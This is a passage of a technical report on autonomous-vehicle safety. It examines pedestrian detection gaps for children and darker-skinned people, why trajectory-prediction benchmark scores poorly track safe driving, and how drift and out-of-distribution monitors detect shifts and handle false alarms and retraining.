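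The same formula gives an interval of about 17 to 24 points for Faster R-CNN's gap for children. The true interval may be somewhat wider because the same child can appear in more than one photograph, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

### Do the results carry over to robotaxis?

One objection to these studies is that robotaxis don't use off-the-shelf research detectors. A developer with millions of miles of recordings can train a much better one, so a miss rate of 26% for children is very weak evidence of the rate in a Waymo car. But a better detector could still miss children disproportionately, even if it missed very few people overall. In Li and colleagues' test, the best detectors had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet, the worst overall, missed them only 1.4 times as often.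 A developer could settle the question for its own cars by publishing miss rates by group. The disputed United Nations entry on performance disparities would encourage assessors to request such results.

Lidar is a good answer to the findings on skin tone. It measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, most of which hit a pedestrian's clothes, so skin tone should make very little difference to the shape it records. Children remain at a disadvantage at longer distances because they are smaller and reflect fewer pulses. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, a rough calculation gives about 180 points on an adult at 20 metres and 68 on a small child. At 60 metres, the adult gets about 20 points and the child seven or eight. Lidar should still help detect children at close range, where they get plenty of points. A lidar detector can also learn from unrepresentative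 data, as did the one that underestimated the size of American cars.

The third reply is that a detector that misses someone in one frame may detect them in a later one. The studies scored single images, whereas a car receives many every second. If Faster R-CNN's misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss a child five times in a row only 0.1% of the time. A tracker that needed three detections would get them after an average of 4.1 frames for a child and 3.2 for an adult. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move about 1.2 metres in the extra time needed for the child.

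But misses in successive frames are rarely independent. A small girl in a grey coat beside a grey van looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that missed her once will probably miss her again. The delay in detecting some children could therefore be far longer than the average.

This reply comes closest of the three to answering the finding on children, because a moving car gets more chances to detect a child as she grows larger in the picture. A detector that misses a child at 45 metres in slow city traffic can still find her in time. Li and colleagues' test included people who appeared as small as 50 pixels tall, many of them presumably far away. Pathiraja and colleagues also found that DETR's confidence no longer differed by body size when people were close to the car. However, they averaged confidence only over the people DETR detected, so the result leaves out any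 children it missed.

None of this helps much if a child first appears close to the car, from between two vans. The car must then recognise her early enough to stop, so developers should measure the distance and time at which it first tracks children and adults reliably. They could compare the two groups in scenes with the same vans, speeds and light. A gap in those results would be much stronger evidence of danger than a gap in detection in single photographs.

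### Remedies and what they cost

Wilson and colleagues tried to narrow the gap without collecting new photographs, by giving darker-skinned people more weight in part of the training loss. When they tripled the weight, the average-precision score rose from 51.8 to 53.9 for darker-skinned people and from 54.6 to 55.8 for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap from 2.8 to 1.9 points. Under the strict 75% limit, the gap fell from 6.3 to 5.1 points with triple the weight, but only to 5.8 with a weight of ten.

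Detection did not get measurably worse for either group, which is encouraging, but these scores came from the same 100 darker-skinned people as before and cover only large, clearly visible pedestrians. Before adopting the remedy, a developer would have to check that it didn't make the detector worse at finding distant pedestrians or cyclists, or cause more false alarms.

Li and colleagues argue that making detectors fairer need not make them less accurate, because the detectors had both lower miss rates and smaller gaps by day than at night. This is weak evidence, since daylight makes everyone easier to detect and engineers can't control it. Wilson's experiment is more relevant because it changed the training and measured the effect on both groups.

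Extra weight is less promising for children if the main problem is that they take up too few pixels. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction would capture a distant child in four times as many pixels, but the computer would also have four times as many to process. If that increased the processing time from 30 to 120 milliseconds, the car would travel another 1.25 metres at 50 km/h before it could react. Developers could avoid most of this delay by using the full resolution only for parts of the picture where a child might appear, such as the gaps between parked cars.

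Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images and adding synthetic pictures of under-represented groups to the training data, but did not test either. Developers can also lower the confidence score at which the car treats something as a person. The car would then detect more children, but it would also brake for more shadows and litter bins. Near a school at 30 km/h, an unnecessary stop is mostly an annoyance, but on a fast road it could cause a rear-end collision.

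## Whether prediction scores measure safe prediction

After a car detects everyone around it, it still has to estimate where they will go. Researchers usually judge trajectory predictors by the distance between their predicted paths and the recorded ones. This distance is easy to measure, but a predictor with smaller errors doesn't always make the car safer.

### How a trajectory predictor works

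A predictor receives the recent track of each road user (positions, speeds and headings) and a map of lanes, road edges, crosswalks and traffic lights. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses one second of past motion to predict the next six seconds.

Predictors often output six possible paths for each road user. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, a paper on detecting unfamiliar scenes while driving, write this output as a weighted mixture:

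p(future) = π₁N₁ + π₂N₂ + … + π_K N_K

Each N is a bell-shaped spread of positions around one path, and each π is the probability of that path.

A training recording shows only one of several possible futures, so a driver who nearly changed lanes counts as one who stayed in lane. The model needs many similar scenes to learn how likely a lane change is.

### The standard scores

Let dₜ be the distance between the predicted and the recorded position at time step t, and let T be the last step. The two basic scores are:

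average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) × Σ dₜ

final displacement error (FDE) = d_T

If a model offers K paths, researchers usually score only the best one:

minADE_K = lowest ADE among the K paths

minFDE_K = lowest FDE among the K paths

A third score counts failures instead of measuring distance:

benchmark miss rate = (road users for whom none of the K paths is close enough at time T) / (all road users predicted)

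A predictor's miss rate is different from a detector's, since the system has already detected the road users whose motion it predicts. Baniodeh and colleagues report that the error tolerance in Waymo's benchmark depends on the road user's speed and on how far ahead the model is predicting.

Scoring the best path makes sense because, when a driver is equally likely to turn left or right, a model that offers both turns is more useful than one that predicts a path down the middle. But best-of-K scores ignore the probabilities a model assigns to its paths, so it gets the same score whether it gave the correct path 90% or 1%.

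### A cut-in with a probability of 3%

Suppose a robotaxi driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is catching up with a car travelling at 15 m/s in the next lane. The predictor outputs six possible paths for that car. The last column gives each path's final error after three seconds if the car cuts in front of the robotaxi.

| Predicted future | Probability | Final error if the car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane at the same speed | 62% | 3.5 m |
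| Stays in its lane and slows gently | 15% | 5.7 m |
| Stays in its lane and speeds up | 12% | 5.7 m |
| Moves to the lane on its far side | 5% | 7.0 m |
| Cuts in | 3% | 0.4 m |
| Stays in its lane and brakes hard | 3% | 22.8 m |

The best-of-six final error is 0.4 metres, an excellent score that the benchmark would not count as a miss. But a planner that acts only on the most likely future would have kept the robotaxi at 25 m/s. If the car enters the lane 12 metres ahead and the predictor takes another second to rank the cut-in as most likely, the gap shrinks to 2 metres before the robotaxi brakes. Even braking at 7 m/s², the robotaxi hits the car at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. If the planner had slowed to 20 m/s as a precaution, the robotaxi would have avoided the collision with about 5 metres to spare, despite the same delay.

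The 3% probability given to the cut-in may have been correct. If 3% of drivers in this position cut in, the prediction was accurate and the planner is at fault, but if 30% do, the prediction was badly wrong. The best-of-six error is 0.4 metres in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Some benchmarks penalise low confidence, for example by adding (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the best path. That raises the error here from 0.4 to about 1.3. However, the penalty cannot exceed 1, so a model can offset much of it by predicting paths a few tens of centimetres more accurately.

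### Bent roads, deleted cars and simulated drives

Three experiments between 2021 and 2023 showed how much the standard scores could miss. The models are now old, but later researchers built on the methods.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from Argoverse, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead into a curve, a double curve or a ripple. They slowed any vehicle going too fast for its new curve, so that a human driver could still have followed the road. For each scene, they searched for the version in which the most predicted points fell off the road.

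On the original roads, three leading models predicted a path that left the road in 1% or 2% of scenes. On the altered roads, they did so in 63%, 66% and 82% of scenes. A simple rule-based model that followed the centre of the lane almost never did. These are worst cases, so the figures don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary winding roads. The researchers also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where a model failed.

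Further training on bent roads reduced one model's failure rate from 66% to 46%. Its average and final errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres, so the benchmark scores did not reflect the improvement.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each scene from a Waymo dataset and mark every road user who might have influenced the Waymo car's driver. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one labeller marked them, yet on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted all the others, such as cars in a distant car park, and had the models predict the Waymo car's path again. The predictions should have stayed the same.

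In one model, MultiPath++, the average best-of-six error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. The overall average rose much less because the error fell in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the increase in the others. Across all the models, the average change per scene was between 25% and 38% of the original error, and in a few scenes the error changed by several metres.

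Some predictions crossed road boundaries after the deletion, which suggests that the models had been inferring the road's position from parked cars. Another explanation is that nearly empty scenes were rare in training. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. This makes the result less surprising, but it matters just as much for a robotaxi that drives down empty streets at night.

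Neither experiment let a car act on the predictions. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) let a simulated car do so in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, using eight predictors, two planners and 50 scenes for each predictor. They rated the driving on speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of someone. They found no significant correlation between these ratings and the predictors' average error on recorded data. With the more sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors.

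Computing time explained some of this. A predictor that assumed everyone would keep the same speed took one millisecond and scored 0.753 for driving, while a neural network called HiVT took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616. When the researchers slowed the simulation about thirtyfold, so that every predictor had plenty of time, the constant-speed predictor scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753.

### Newer predictors and two kinds of planner

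Bouzidi and colleagues repeated the driving test with newer models. They trained them on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. The average best-of-six error rose only slightly on the new dataset, for example from 0.50 to 0.57 metres for Wayformer. Training on varied data therefore seems to help with unfamiliar places. But the error rose to 0.87 metres in 50 simulated scenes where accurate prediction matters most, because the car and another road user were on course to reach the same point within three seconds of each other.

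One planner used only the most likely future. The other made separate plans for different futures but kept them identical for the first few moments, so the car could see what happened before committing to one. In the cut-in example, the second planner could slow the car slightly and keep a plan to brake. The table gives the number of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision, calculated from the published percentages.

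| Predictor | Parameters | minFDE₆ | Collisions, likeliest future only | Collisions, several futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 65.2 million | 1.31 m | 6 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 1.40 m | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 1.07 m | 7 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 1.15 m | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Autobot | 1.5 million | 1.27 m | 7 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
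| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 million | 3.20 m | 7 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Recorded future | none | 0 m | 6 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The choice of planner affected collisions more than the choice of predictor. With the six learned models, the first planner had 40 collisions in 300 runs and the second had 16. The first planner had six collisions even when the researchers gave it the recorded future, so better predictions could not have prevented every collision. Part of the second planner's advantage may come from caution, because it drove about 12% more slowly.

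Bouzidi and colleagues stress that a smaller model can drive as well as a larger one. With the second planner, MTR-Mini had one collision and MTR had four in 50 scenes, but that difference could easily be chance.

They also found that Autobot's predictions fluctuated about twice as much from moment to moment as those of the larger models. The planner that used only the most likely future drove worst with Autobot, probably because it had to keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between steady predictions and good driving, so the effect of steadiness may depend on the planner.

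### ControlledShifts

The most systematic recent test of unfamiliar scenes is a benchmark by Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*. They took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset and divided them in four ways, each time keeping about 15% for the final test. One division was random. The other three created a deliberate difference between training and test data:

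- **Background road users:** the test set contains the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, and the researchers deleted those road users from it.
- **Safety:** the test set contains the scenes that score highest for danger to the car, such as those in which several vehicles cross its path.
- **Road layout:** the test set contains maps that differ from the rest, mostly long, straight roads with few junctions.

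They trained four well-known models and a "naive" one that received only the car's own past motion, with no map or other road users. The table shows how much the best-of-six final error changed between familiar scenes and the test set. The last row gives the average change in the collision rate, the share of scenes where a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path.

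| Model | Random split | Background road users | Safety | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR (reduced version) | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Average | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |
| Average change in collision rate | −0.2% | −21.9% | +25.6% | −5.4% |

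The safety test is the most informative because it had the smallest average increase in final error, and a rise of just 2% in the benchmark miss rate, but the only large increase in collision rate. A developer who checked only the distance scores would have underestimated the problem in the most dangerous scenes.

The decline in the first test is harder to interpret because the naive model's error also rose, by 12.3%. That model never received the other road users, so deleting them could not have affected it. The test scenes must therefore have been harder in some other way, which could explain about half of the decline in Wayformer and MTR.

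Comparing models also showed that a more accurate model can be less safe. On familiar scenes in the random split, Wayformer had the lowest final error, at 2.3 metres, but its predicted paths came too close to another road user in 6.0% of scenes. AutoBot's final error was slightly higher, at 2.5 metres, but its paths came too close in only 1.7% of scenes.

Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in two scores. "Quality" compares a model's errors with the naive model's, and "stability" compares them with the same model's errors on the random split. Wayformer ranks first for quality and AutoBot last for stability. The naive model has the highest average stability because, as a poor predictor, it has little accuracy to lose. An assessor who considered only stability would therefore favour the worst model.

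The researchers trained each model once per division, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also used a reduced version of MTR and only part of the dataset. The benchmark compares predictions with recordings, so it doesn't show whether a car that used those predictions would crash.

### Failures peculiar to prediction

**Errors inherited from perception.** A predictor can be wrong because its input is wrong. Suppose perception places a car 20 centimetres too far left at the start of a one-second track and 20 centimetres too far right at the end. The car then appears to be drifting sideways at 0.4 m/s, and a predictor that extends this motion for five seconds will add 2 metres of sideways error, more than half a lane. Uber's software in Tempe had a more basic version of this problem, because it discarded an object's track whenever the object's label changed. Errors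 can also come from the class assigned to an object. A pickup under tow follows the tow truck, but a predictor that receives it as an ordinary vehicle may predict that it will steer its own course. Tran and colleagues gave their predictors perfect perception, and acknowledge that this leaves out much of the difficulty of real driving.

**Other people react to the car.** If a recording shows a human driver edging into a queue and the driver behind letting him in, a model may learn that drivers in that position give way. But if a cautious robotaxi waits for a gap instead of edging in, the driver behind has no reason to slow down, and the prediction fails. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) calls this mutual dependence the "dynamics gap". Tran and colleagues attribute to it 77% of the mismatch between prediction error on recorded data and driving performance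 with one planner, and 70% with the other. When they instead measured prediction error during simulated driving, it correlated strongly with driving performance.

A prediction can also make itself come true. If the software predicts that a woman at the kerb will wait, the car keeps its speed, and she has to wait. The prediction counts as correct, although she would have crossed if the car had slowed down.

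A driver who is about to cut in may have driven straight until that moment, leaving no sign of the move in the car's past motion. Bahari and colleagues observed that in most training scenes the past motion contains enough information to predict the future, so a model can score well without learning to handle scenes where it doesn't. Camera images might help by showing an indicator or a turned head, which is one argument for end-to-end models. If there is no sign, the best possible prediction is an accurate probability, and safety depends on how the planner uses it.

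### Separate tests or tests in the driving loop?

Researchers disagree about whether open-loop tests of a predictor are a useful measure of safety. An open-loop test compares the model's output with a recording, so the output can't change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the output, and its actions affect what happens next.

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, and they help engineers find the faulty part, whereas a crash in simulation may be caused by the predictor, the planner or the simulator. Baniodeh and colleagues' scaling study also supports these tests, because open-loop errors and failures in simulated drives fell together as the models grew. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides further support. Simulated driving improved along a similar curve as training data grew, although the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes for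 the model trained by imitation.

Critics reply that a predictor is good if it works well with a particular planner, and Bouzidi and colleagues' results support this. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores often penalise reasonable alternatives. A model that predicts a lane change will happen one second earlier than it does has a large distance error, though the prediction would have been useful.

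Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for systems that plan the car's own path, a task related to prediction. Across seven systems, distance error had no significant correlation with driving scores in simulation, and the system with the lowest error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the driving test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice of score may therefore matter more than whether the test is open-loop, although eight systems is a very small sample.

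Closed-loop scores can be misleading too. Under one set of scoring rules that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the driving score by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slowness penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions and distance errors separately at every half-second instead of using such a combined score.

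Both sides may be right about different comparisons. Baniodeh and colleagues changed little except the scale of one design, much as a developer might compare a model with a larger version of it. The link is much weaker across different designs from different companies, which an assessor has to judge. A developer can face the same difficulty when it changes its method, as Waymo did in August 2025, before its cars began passing stopped school buses.

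A larger experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could rank a dozen predictors of different designs, with several versions of each, by their open-loop scores. They could then run all of them with the same planner in a simulator with realistic perception errors and road users who react, and check whether the ranking by collisions matched. They would need about 1,100 independent scenes for each predictor, far more than 50, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 2% from one of 4%. If the ranking changed with a second planner, assessors would have to test each predictor with the planner it will actually use.

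Developers could check the probabilities against recordings they already have. If a predictor has given a cut-in a 3% chance on 10,000 occasions, about 300 of those drivers should have cut in. If 900 did, the predictor has been giving the planner a third of the true risk, even if its best-of-six error was small.

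## Whether drift can be noticed and corrected in time

A predictor that accurately estimates how likely other cars are to cut in may become inaccurate within a year, because roads, rules and habits change after release. The danger depends on how soon somebody notices the change and how long a safe correction takes.

### What drifts on the road

The table uses invented examples to show which changes are concept drift in the strict sense, where the right answer for the same input changes.

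| What changes | Example | Concept drift in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Road users | Delivery robots start crossing at junctions, as e-scooters did before them | No, the old pictures keep their labels |
| Signs | A city replaces painted signs with illuminated ones | No, unless an old sign gets a new meaning |
| Rules | A city lets cyclists turn right at a red light | Yes, a cyclist who used to wait now goes |
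| Seasons | Heavy coats, low sun, snow over lane markings | No, and a foreseeable season is a gap in the data rather than drift |
| Sensors | A lens gets scratched, or a new camera shows colours differently | Mostly no, but a tilted camera changes the distance that belongs to the same picture |
| Cities | A fleet trained in Phoenix starts work in Boston | Partly: the streets are new inputs, but drivers may also behave differently in similar scenes |
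| Habits | Pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, and step out more often | Yes |

The cars themselves cause this change in pedestrians' habits. If the developer retrains the predictor to expect people to step out, the cars will probably drive more cautiously, and pedestrians may then step out even more often.

A developer could measure drift by keeping one old model unchanged and running it every month on a fresh, labelled sample of the fleet's recordings. Any rise in the error rate would then come from changes on the road or in the sensors. In the studies discussed below, researchers instead altered pictures or tracks, used simulators or withheld parts of a dataset. None of the studies followed a working fleet over months, so they can't show how fast a robotaxi's models get worse.

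In *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on 1,613 simulated pictures of traffic signs in normal conditions. They tested it on pictures with changes such as tilted signs, darkness, rain and fog. Its precision (the share of reported signs that were correct) was 58%, while a second model, trained on both normal and altered pictures, reached 97.5%. But the test set apparently had only 32 pictures, four for each of eight signs. The second model also had 2.7 times as many training pictures, which may explain part of the gain. Since any developer can foresee rain and darkness, the first model's failure looks more like a gap in the training data than drift.

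### Why the right answers arrive late or never

The most direct way to notice drift would be to track the error rate, but a car on the road has no correct labels to compare with its output. When a detector misses a pedestrian, nothing in its output shows that somebody was there. A person has to look at the recording to find the miss, and a fleet records far more than people can review.

Later recordings can reveal some errors without anyone labelling the data. A few seconds after a model predicts where people will go, the recording shows where they went. Similarly, if a detector first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, she was presumably also there a second earlier, when the car was 14 metres further back. But this check can't reveal somebody the detector never finds, and nobody can know what a pedestrian would have done if the car had driven differently.

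Labelling a random sample gets around some of this, but it takes a lot of work. If a detector's miss rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the developer needs about 3,500 labelled pedestrians from separate encounters to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the rise affects only people on a new kind of scooter, and they are 1 in 500 of the people on the street, a random sample would have to include about 1.75 million people to contain 3,500 of them. Developers therefore look for warning signs that don't need labels.

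### Comparing field data with training data

One approach is to compare the cars' recent recordings with the training data. A method called SafeML does this with cumulative distributions. For a measured value such as brightness, F(v) is the share of pictures with a value of v or less. Engineers calculate one curve from the training pictures of a class and another from recent pictures, then measure how far apart the curves are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for example, is the largest vertical gap:

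D = max | F_training(v) − F_field(v) |

If 40% of the training pictures of pedestrians have a brightness of 80 or less, but 70% of December's pictures do, D is at least 0.30.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tested five such distances on nuImages, a set of 93,000 annotated street pictures. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes and compared the distances with its accuracy in each class. Accuracy averaged 91% but was 76% for barriers, which also had a larger distance. The researchers attribute both results to the variety of barriers in the pictures. They conclude that distance and accuracy are correlated, and that a car could use this to notice concept drift early.

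The experiment doesn't support the second conclusion. The test pictures were a random half of the dataset's own validation set, so nothing had drifted. The result may show only that varied classes are harder to learn. The researchers also used objects that people had already labelled, whereas a car has no cropped image of a pedestrian its detector missed. They reported that the software was too slow for real-time use and that they still had to find a distance at which it should raise an alarm.

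In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) propose that a car should stop or hand over control when its data shift beyond a measured limit. They looked for such a limit in what they call a toy example. They trained a network to steer in a driving game, then brightened or darkened the pictures by up to 120 on a scale of 0 to 255. The steering was still safe after they added 40 to every pixel, barely followed the road at 80 and failed at 120. For one pair of frames, the overlap between their colour histograms fell from 83% without a shift to 63%, 28% and 11% at those three levels. The overlap works well here because the whole picture changes, but a man on an unfamiliar scooter would hardly affect the overlap.

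Comparing inputs can't detect concept drift in the strict sense unless the inputs change too. When a city starts letting cyclists turn on red, its junctions look the same that day as the day before. The predictor's errors would reveal the change, because recordings soon show which cyclists turned.

### Scores for a single scene

An out-of-distribution score rates how unfamiliar a single picture or scene is. Engineers can train a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, then treat any picture it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. They can also compare the detector's internal values with those it produced on training data, or treat low confidence as a warning.

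*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such methods. Researchers often test them by training a classifier on some classes of picture and then showing it classes it has never seen. The results conflict, and several methods that had done well in their original papers performed poorly in an earlier study by some of the review team.

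Ferreira and colleagues also question whether monitors should detect unfamiliarity. A network may easily find a pedestrian in an unfamiliar carnival costume and can still make an error on an ordinary picture. They want researchers to judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches. Scores based on the network's confidence seem to be worse at catching wrong outputs than at finding unfamiliar pictures.

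Model uncertainty is another possible signal. Engineers can train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network, which they run repeatedly with random parts switched off. If the predicted positions of a pedestrian vary widely, the car should rely on them less. But networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake, and repeated runs take time. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, report 38.7 milliseconds for a group of networks and 29.4 for dropout, compared with 5.1 for their own monitor, which runs the predictor once.

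### Forecasting the past

De Vita and colleagues found a way to test a predictor on the current scene without waiting for the future. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the road user's observed track, for example the last five seconds, into two halves.
2. Give the first half to the predictor's encoder, the part that summarises the scene, and have an added decoder predict the second half.
3. Compare this prediction with the real second half, which the car has already seen, to get a loss.
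4. Calculate the gradient of that loss, meaning how strongly it responds to small changes in the values entering the decoder's last layer.

The size of the gradient is the score:

S = ‖ ∂L_past / ∂h ‖

L_past is the loss and h is the input to the last layer. A large gradient means the network's internal representation of the scene would have to change a lot to fit the latest observations. The monitor doesn't change the original predictor, so it can't make the predictions worse.

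De Vita and colleagues tested the method on Shifts, a dataset whose test scenes include two cities and several kinds of weather missing from the training data. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. Their method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and 51% to 53% for the uncertainty-based methods published with the dataset. The loss alone scored 51%, so nearly all the benefit came from the gradient.

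Researchers removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the Argoverse training data, then recognised those manoeuvres as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 70% to 79%. The results varied between runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so an alarm set for large gradients would have missed many unfamiliar scenes.

In a driving simulator, the score separated 1,000 episodes that ended in a collision from 1,000 safe ones with an AUROC of 96% to 99.9%, one second before impact. The calculation took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But a car one second from a crash may already be moving oddly, which would make it easier to recognise than ordinary traffic in a new city. AUROC also does not reflect how rare dangerous scenes are.

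### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is shifted, and that a monitor catches 95% of the shifted frames but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. A million frames contain 100 shifted frames, so the monitor raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of frames that are shifted, t is the share of shifted frames the monitor catches, and f is the share of ordinary frames it wrongly flags. For half its alarms to be right, this monitor could flag only about 1 ordinary frame in 10,500.

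A monitor that checks ten frames per second with a 1% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Ferreira and colleagues note that monitors usually respond by braking or by returning control to a human. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and the car can't brake hard at every alarm because sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Slowing slightly would do less harm, though doing so every ten seconds would still be a nuisance.

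### Pooling over time

A monitor can judge several frames together. Suppose it flags 95% of shifted frames and 1% of ordinary ones, and raises an alarm only after flagging three frames in a row. If its errors were independent, it would catch 86% of shifts that last three frames (0.95³) and wrongly flag only one ordinary three-frame stretch in a million (0.01³). If 1 stretch in 10,000 were shifted, about 99% of the alarms would be right.

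But false alarms, like missed detections, are rarely independent from frame to frame. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row will occur in 1 of every 400 ordinary stretches, and only about 3% of the alarms will be correct.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, pools evidence without needing an unbroken run:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln( g(eₜ) / f(eₜ) ) )

In this formula, eₜ is the latest prediction error, f gives how common an error of that size is in familiar traffic, and g gives how common it is after a shift. An error twice as common after a shift adds about 0.7 to the sum, and an error half as common subtracts 0.7. With an alarm threshold of 3, five errors of the first kind in a row would set off the alarm. The sum can't fall below zero, so an hour of easy driving doesn't cancel out later evidence.

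Guo and Su observed that prediction errors in familiar traffic fall into a low group and a high group. An error that is normal at a busy junction may be suspicious on an empty motorway, so their version uses a separate threshold for each group. They tested it with two older predictors on three datasets, altering the vehicles' tracks from a chosen moment onward to mislead the predictors.

Guo and Su's monitor reached an AUROC of 93% with one predictor and 95% with the other. But the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over stricter and looser settings, was only 0.11 and 0.20. Most alarms would therefore be false on average, although this monitor did better than all the others in the test. The main results also depend on engineers knowing how errors are distributed after the shift, which is impossible in a truly new situation. Without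 this assumption, the AUROC fell from 95% to 89.5%.

Pooling also takes time. The alarm came after 8.2 steps on average with full knowledge of the shift and 12.4 without it. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reported average delays of 3 to 8 samples. At ten steps per second, 8.2 to 12.4 steps take about one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 to 17 metres. At two steps per second, they take four to six seconds. Either delay is short enough for the car to slow down in a district where traffic behaves strangely, but too long for it to react to a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

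Distance errors can also be a weak warning of danger, as the ControlledShifts benchmark showed.

### Pooling over the fleet

A fleet operator can compare alarms from different cars. This works best when the change stays in one place. Suppose a city replaces a sign and 200 robotaxis pass it in a day. If each car checks it once, about 190 will raise an alarm, compared with two at an ordinary sign. A harmless oddity, such as a mirrored shopfront, might also set off every car, but a person can check it once and dismiss it.

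New scooters are harder to notice because they can turn up anywhere. If 1,000 of 10 million frames showed them, the number of alarms would rise from about 100,000 to 100,940. That increase would be noticeable if the frames were independent, because random variation would then rarely change the total by more than about 600. But if rain raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, it would add 10,000 alarms and hide the increase caused by the scooters. The developer would have to compare wet days with other wet days, or group the flagged frames by similarity and have people look at each group.

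This kind of pooling protects later cars but not the first one to meet the change. It suits drift fairly well, because a new vehicle type usually spreads over months. It helps little with a rule that takes effect overnight, which the developer can learn about more easily from the city's announcements.

### Retraining without losing old skills

Once people confirm that the road has changed, the developer can keep its cars away from the affected places while it prepares a new model. Ferreira and colleagues report that companies commonly store huge numbers of frames for later labelling and retraining. The labels can come from people, other sensors or other models. Labels from another model are cheap but repeat its mistakes.

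Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. If engineers continue training a detector only on scooter riders, they also change weights it uses to recognise cyclists, and it may start to miss cyclists. Engineers can reduce this risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by retraining from scratch on all the data that is still correct.

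Hossain and colleagues trained their second model on such a mixture. But they tested both models only on altered pictures, so their result doesn't show whether the second model got worse at reading signs in ordinary daylight.

Engineers can run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions of a model on the same cases, to find any that only the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians. The new one finds 40 of those but misses 15 people the old one found. Its miss rate falls from 1% to 0.75%, but if 12 of the 15 use wheelchairs, the update has probably made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users. Engineers should therefore examine every new failure as well as the totals.

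The monitors need new tests too. Salvi and colleagues point out that engineers have to allow for retraining when they design a monitor, because one that tracks the values inside a network may stop working when retraining changes those values. Their monitor instead learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, street type and image contrast to the detector's errors. Engineers can update these rules with results from the retrained model, but they need labelled examples to do so.

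### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the new software runs in the car on live sensor data while the old software does the driving. Engineers then review the moments when the two disagree. This tests the update on real streets without putting anyone at risk from its errors, and most disagreements don't need labels until someone decides to examine them.

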